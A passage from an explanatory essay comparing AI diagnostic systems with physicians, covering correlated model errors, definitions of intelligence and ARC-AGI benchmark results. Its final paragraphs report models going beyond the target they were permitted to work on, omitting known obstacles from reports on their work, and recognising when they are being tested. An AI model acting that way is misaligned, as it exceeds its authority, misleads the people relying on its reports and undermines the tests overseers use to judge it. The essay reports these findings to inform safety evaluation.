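The physicians who saw the cases also failed on seven of the eight. Physicians were wrong 43% of the time overall, so if their failures were unrelated to the systems' failures, we would expect them to fail on three or four of these cases at most. Some of the cases may have been very hard, or the answer key may have been wrong, since the cases were invented. Only one or two physicians saw each case. If the key was right, passing these seven cases to those physicians would not have helped, and replacing the physicians with an AI system would not have done any harm.

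Larger studies also find that models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because a well-written question has one especially tempting wrong answer that would attract people too. More worryingly, more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and used different designs. As models improve, agreement between them may become weaker evidence that they are right.

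Shared errors can also distort tests that use a language model as the judge. Kim and colleagues found that a judge without an answer key overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer correct when it would have made the same mistake. The judges in Microsoft's study and in NOHARM could refer to published diagnoses or physicians' ratings, which limits this problem.

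### One model in many hospitals

If most hospitals bought the same model, a patient who went elsewhere for a second opinion might get the same mistake again. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a more accurate algorithm can make decisions worse overall when everyone uses it. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, one after the other. If both use the same ranking, the second firm gets the next candidate on a list whose errors have already affected the first choice. If each firm makes its own ranking, the second benefits from an independent judgement. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither used it. This can't happen if the algorithm is accurate enough, since a perfect ranking would produce the best possible hires.

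A later paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), finds that shared advice doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market. Neither result applies directly to medicine, because hospitals don't compete for a limited supply of correct diagnoses. If every hospital switches to a model that makes fewer errors, patients will get fewer wrong first diagnoses.

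Second opinions may become less useful if hospitals share a model. Suppose that doctors misdiagnose 150 of 1,000 patients, with independent errors at each hospital, while a shared model misdiagnoses the same 100 everywhere. If all the misdiagnosed patients went to another hospital and accepted the right answer when they got it, the doctors would leave about 23 people with a wrong diagnosis and the model would leave 100. The doctors would leave fewer than the model only if more than about 39% of misdiagnosed patients sought a second opinion. The true threshold is probably higher, because doctors' errors aren't independent.

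A shared model also has an advantage, as Waymo's software does, because one successful correction fixes the same mistake everywhere. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and hospitals that all get the same wrong answer won't discover it by comparing results.

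## Abstract puzzles: whether outscoring people shows intelligence

The language models that share these mistakes can do far more than diagnose. The same model can also rebook a flight and write software, so people are more tempted to call it intelligent when it beats doctors than they were when a statistical formula did. Whether they are right depends on what intelligence is. The best-known attempt to test intelligence separately from skill is ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence), a series of abstract puzzles.

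### One puzzle, and Chollet's definition

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grid has winding green lines on a black background, and the second is the same except that any black area completely enclosed by green has turned yellow. People need about 30 seconds for an average puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the tests.

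In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what its designers built into it, how much experience it has had and how different the new tasks are from that experience. Skill at a single task is weak evidence of this efficiency, because developers can increase skill by adding training data. Suppose two students learn to recognise 90% of skin cancers, one from 100 photographs and the other from 100,000. They have the same error rate, but the first learned much more efficiently.

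By this definition, a system that only diagnoses well has shown skill but not intelligence, however many doctors it beats. The difference matters little to a hospital whose patients resemble those in the training data, but it becomes important when a new disease appears. In early 2020, for example, nobody had 100,000 scans of Covid-19 patients to train a system on.

### Definitions based on performance

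Other researchers think performance is the right thing to measure if the test is broad enough. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. His best argument was that we can't observe other people's thoughts either. We assume they think because of what they say and do, so it would be a double standard to demand more from a machine. The test is hard because the judge can ask for a poem, a sum or a chess move. A general language model can take it, unlike a system that only reads mammograms.

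Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned breadth into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi,\mu)$$

Here $V$ is the total reward the agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes that environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

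This measure is a weighted average of performance, like standardised accuracy, but it weights environments by their simplicity instead of weighting patient types by their frequency. It is a good counterexample to the claim that no average could measure intelligence. It also rewards fast learning, because an agent that is slow to understand an environment collects less reward there. A system that diagnosed perfectly and did nothing else would score almost zero, because it would earn reward in few environments, and those would get little weight since a hospital takes a very long program to describe.

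Nobody can calculate $K$ in general, so researchers can only approximate the score. Chollet also has a more basic objection to Legg and Hutter's formula, which doesn't adjust for what an agent knew at the start. If designers built in the solutions to the simplest environments, their agent could score well without learning anything.

Under a third, more practical proposal, a problem counts as solved once the best system beats a human baseline. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that this is the convention among machine-learning researchers. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, refined it by ranking systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Narrow and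 general systems are ranked separately, so a diagnostic system could be superhuman without being generally intelligent. The ranking deliberately ignores how a system works, which suits an employer or regulator who needs to know what it can do.

But showing that a system ranks at a high percentile requires testing many people. Microsoft's system outscored all 21 physicians in the 2025 preprint. Even if they were a random sample of skilled doctors, up to 13% of such doctors could be better than the system, at the 95% confidence level ($1 - 0.05^{1/21}$). That would be enough to call it "competent", but not quite "expert". To show that it was a "virtuoso", researchers would have to test about 300 doctors, and the system would have to outscore all of them.

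### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no test of behaviour can define intelligence. He imagined programmers who list every possible typed conversation of a certain length in which one side's replies are all sensible. Their machine finds a conversation on the list that starts like the current one and sends the next line. It would pass Turing's test, but Block thought any intelligence in its replies would belong to the programmers.

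Nobody could build this machine. If the judge chose from only 1,000 sentences at each of 40 turns, it would have to store $10^{120}$ conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A defender of Turing can therefore accept Block's argument about the definition of intelligence and still treat passing the test as excellent evidence of it, because any machine that can be built must use a cleverer method than looking up whole conversations.

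That defence is weaker for narrower tasks. Twenty yes-or-no findings have only about a million combinations, so a phone could store the best diagnosis for each one. On a medical test that used only those findings, the phone could beat doctors by looking up its answers. Block's argument is therefore a practical objection to calling some narrow diagnostic systems intelligent. For a general model, it mostly shows why the test questions have to be new.

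ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the puzzles, consists of small video games. The ARC Prize Foundation released a working version of Block's machine for it, a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying moves that people had made. The foundation wanted to show that scores on those games prove nothing. An AI system called Tycho also scores 100% on the public games, according to its developers' report on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Tycho builds a model of each game and uses it to plan, but a reader couldn't tell that from the score.

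### Performance and competence

A machine can also have an ability and still score badly on a test of it. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied a distinction from the study of language and child development between competence, which is what someone knows or can do, and performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. People who know their language well still stumble over words when they are tired. Firestone argued that a machine may likewise fail a test for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested, and that researchers should give people and machines comparable limits before deciding that one of them lacks it.

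Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a dog that scores zero on a written intelligence test, at least in part because it can't read. Burden recommends measuring capabilities instead of raw scores. For a system that solves mazes, the raw score is the share it solves, which falls if the tester adds harder mazes. A capability would be the largest maze it can reliably solve, which should stay the same. A diagnostic equivalent might be how unusual a patient's symptoms can be before the system starts to fail. A new clinic would learn more from that than from an error rate.

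Firestone's distinction between performance and competence applies to doctors as well as to narrow and general AI systems. Generalist doctors scored 47% on Microsoft's emergency cases, but that was their performance when they couldn't see a patient or ask a colleague.

### How the models caught up

For several years, language models did badly on Chollet's puzzles, even when trained on more and more text. Scores rose sharply only when companies built models that reason at length before answering. In March 2025, Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about five minutes each. At the time, ordinary language models scored 0% and reasoning systems scored less than 10% (ARC Prize, 2025). By December, the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6%, according to its review of that year's competition. Models have since scored above 90%.

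Whether AI models have overtaken people depends on the human baseline. Every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two people, which is why ARC Prize describes it as 100% solvable by humans. But the average person who took the test scored 60%. A model that scored 70% would beat that average by 10 points but fall 30 points short of what the group solved collectively.

By Chollet's definition, the rise to 90% could also partly reflect skill rather than intelligence. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this has happened, deliberately or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the numbers in a puzzle to the colours that ARC-AGI uses, although nobody had told it the code or named the test. This is good evidence that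 the model had seen ARC-AGI puzzles in training, but it doesn't show how much that training raised its score.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is harder to prepare for. Each game uses a 64-by-64 grid, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to experiment to learn what the guards do and how to win. Most of the games are private, and the designers made them unlike the public ones.

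The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human moves}}{\text{AI moves}}\right)^2$$

A model that takes twice as many moves as the human baseline on a level gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, but the total can't exceed 100%.

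ARC Prize announced that humans could solve 100% of the games, while the best model at the launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. momom2, a forum user who had read the whole paper, called this contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that the researchers had adjusted the measurement until it gave the result they wanted.

Part of this criticism is fair, because the two percentages measure different things. A game counts as solvable if at least two of about ten people finish it. If each person had only a one-in-five chance of finishing, a game would still pass that test 62% of the time. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. The average player would therefore score well below 100% under the rule ARC Prize applies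 to models.

The human move count also comes only from players who completed the level. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's total, but switched to the median because one lucky choice could set an unreasonably tight standard. When only two people finished a game, the median for its last level is based on just those two.

The choice of games also favours people. The designers tested 414 candidate games and used 135, none of which people had found too hard. Microsoft's puzzle cases had the opposite bias, because the journal chose them partly for being hard for doctors.

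But the scoring rule can't explain a result as low as 0.50%. The testers stop a model after five times the human number of moves, so any level it completes earns at least 4%. To score 0.50% overall, Opus 4.6 must have failed levels worth at least seven-eighths of the marks. The gap at launch was real, even though "100%" exaggerated what a typical person could do.

### Why the harness changed the score

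Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and sends its moves back. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at several settings, which control how much the model reasons before each move:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
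| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model can write notes to itself, but it loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to keep that reasoning and summarise the earlier parts of a long game. The adapter made more difference than the reasoning setting. Astra did far better with the adapter and reasoning set to "none" than without the adapter and reasoning set to maximum.

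OpenAI had complained about this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level, but Sol finished all six once it could keep its reasoning. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that using the same setup for every company keeps the comparison fair.

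Each side was right about a different comparison. The Standard harness is better for comparing one company's model with another's. For comparing a model with people, the adapter seems fairer, since a person remembers why they made their last move, while playing with the Standard harness is like having amnesia and keeping a diary. By Firestone's reasoning, Sol's 7.8% partly reflected lost memory. ARC Prize now publishes both results. Some news reports still compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits its own coverage did. Astra's comparable score, with the Standard harness, is 62.7%.

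A harness can also contain human expertise, which is a better reason to distrust a score. Researchers at Duke University built one around three of the public games, and it raised Opus 4.6's score on a version of another game from 0% to 97.1%. On a different game, the model scored 0% with or without it. The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that such tools don't carry over to unfamiliar games, and that models had no trouble perceiving the grids, since Opus 4.6 scored so well with the right strategy.

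That second conclusion is less secure. The Duke harness let the model use code to analyse past frames, which may have helped it read them. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) attributes performance on ARC-AGI-3 mainly to perception, not planning. If so, a model that scores badly may be like Burden's dog, because it has to find the objects in a grid of 4,096 numbers, while people see a picture.

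### Why ARC Prize didn't call it general intelligence

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. At its maximum setting with the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back on this model as the arrival of AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

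ARC Prize disagreed. It had said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks, and "any skill a human can" covers far more than games on a grid. Developers can also train for any fixed test, so passing one can only show that a particular gap has closed. That justifies releasing a harder test each time models master the last, as ARC Prize has done, though a sceptic might accuse it of unfairly changing the standard.

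Astra's result is still much better evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense than any diagnostic error rate. The games were new, nobody explained them, and the model learned them in fewer moves than people did. But Chollet's definition takes prior training into account, and the ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't include Astra's. It counts only moves, so a model that had practised on a million similar games would get the same score as one that had never seen a game, for the same number of moves.

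*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* points out that thinking doesn't affect the score either, since only moves count. People still cost far less. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. Human testers were paid about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished. Even if they finished only 42% of the games they tried, they cost about $35 per finished game.

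Later results strengthen the case that these tests no longer separate people from machines. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter. Faisal also reports that the winning entry in this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%, and that the best ARC-AGI-2 entry scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. The competition entries can run offline, so high scores no longer depend on a large company's servers.

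### Whether intelligence would make a system safer

Safety doesn't require intelligence. A glucose meter is safe enough to use because it does one thing, its manufacturer can test it across the whole range of blood sugar levels, and people know when not to rely on it. Like the meter, the software that sorted mammograms in the Swedish trial had no general ability.

Intelligence in Chollet's sense could still prevent one kind of error. A system trained on typical patients may fail when a patient has a combination of symptoms that wasn't in its training data. If it could learn from a few observations, as Astra did in the games, it might detect that its usual rule didn't apply and find a better one. This is the strongest reason to expect a more intelligent system to be safer, and it applies most to atypical patients, for whom averages are least informative. But nobody has shown that skill at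 unfamiliar games carries over to these patients, and general ability predicted safety poorly among the stronger models in the NOHARM study.

Generality also makes a system harder to test. Burden points out that the number of cases needed to cover a task rises exponentially with the number of ways the cases can vary. If a narrow system takes three inputs with ten possible values each, a tester can try all 1,000 combinations. With ten such inputs, there are 10 billion. People can ask a language model for anything, so its inputs vary in far more ways than that. A more capable system can also be harder to supervise. Kulveit and colleagues cite research in which improving an AI system's accuracy could make the person and system less effective as a team, because people found it harder to predict when a complex model would be wrong.

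An intelligent system can also be better at doing something that nobody wanted. So far, the evidence on whether more capable models are more obedient is mixed. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. But Live Science reports that OpenAI then abandoned the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

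OpenAI did release GPT-6.2 Astra. Its safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. In a hospital, that could mean a confident diagnosis that doesn't mention a missing blood result. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A glucose meter can't recognise a test, so its laboratory results are a fair guide to how it will work at home. A model that can may behave differently with patients, so even a perfect score is weaker evidence of how it will treat them.
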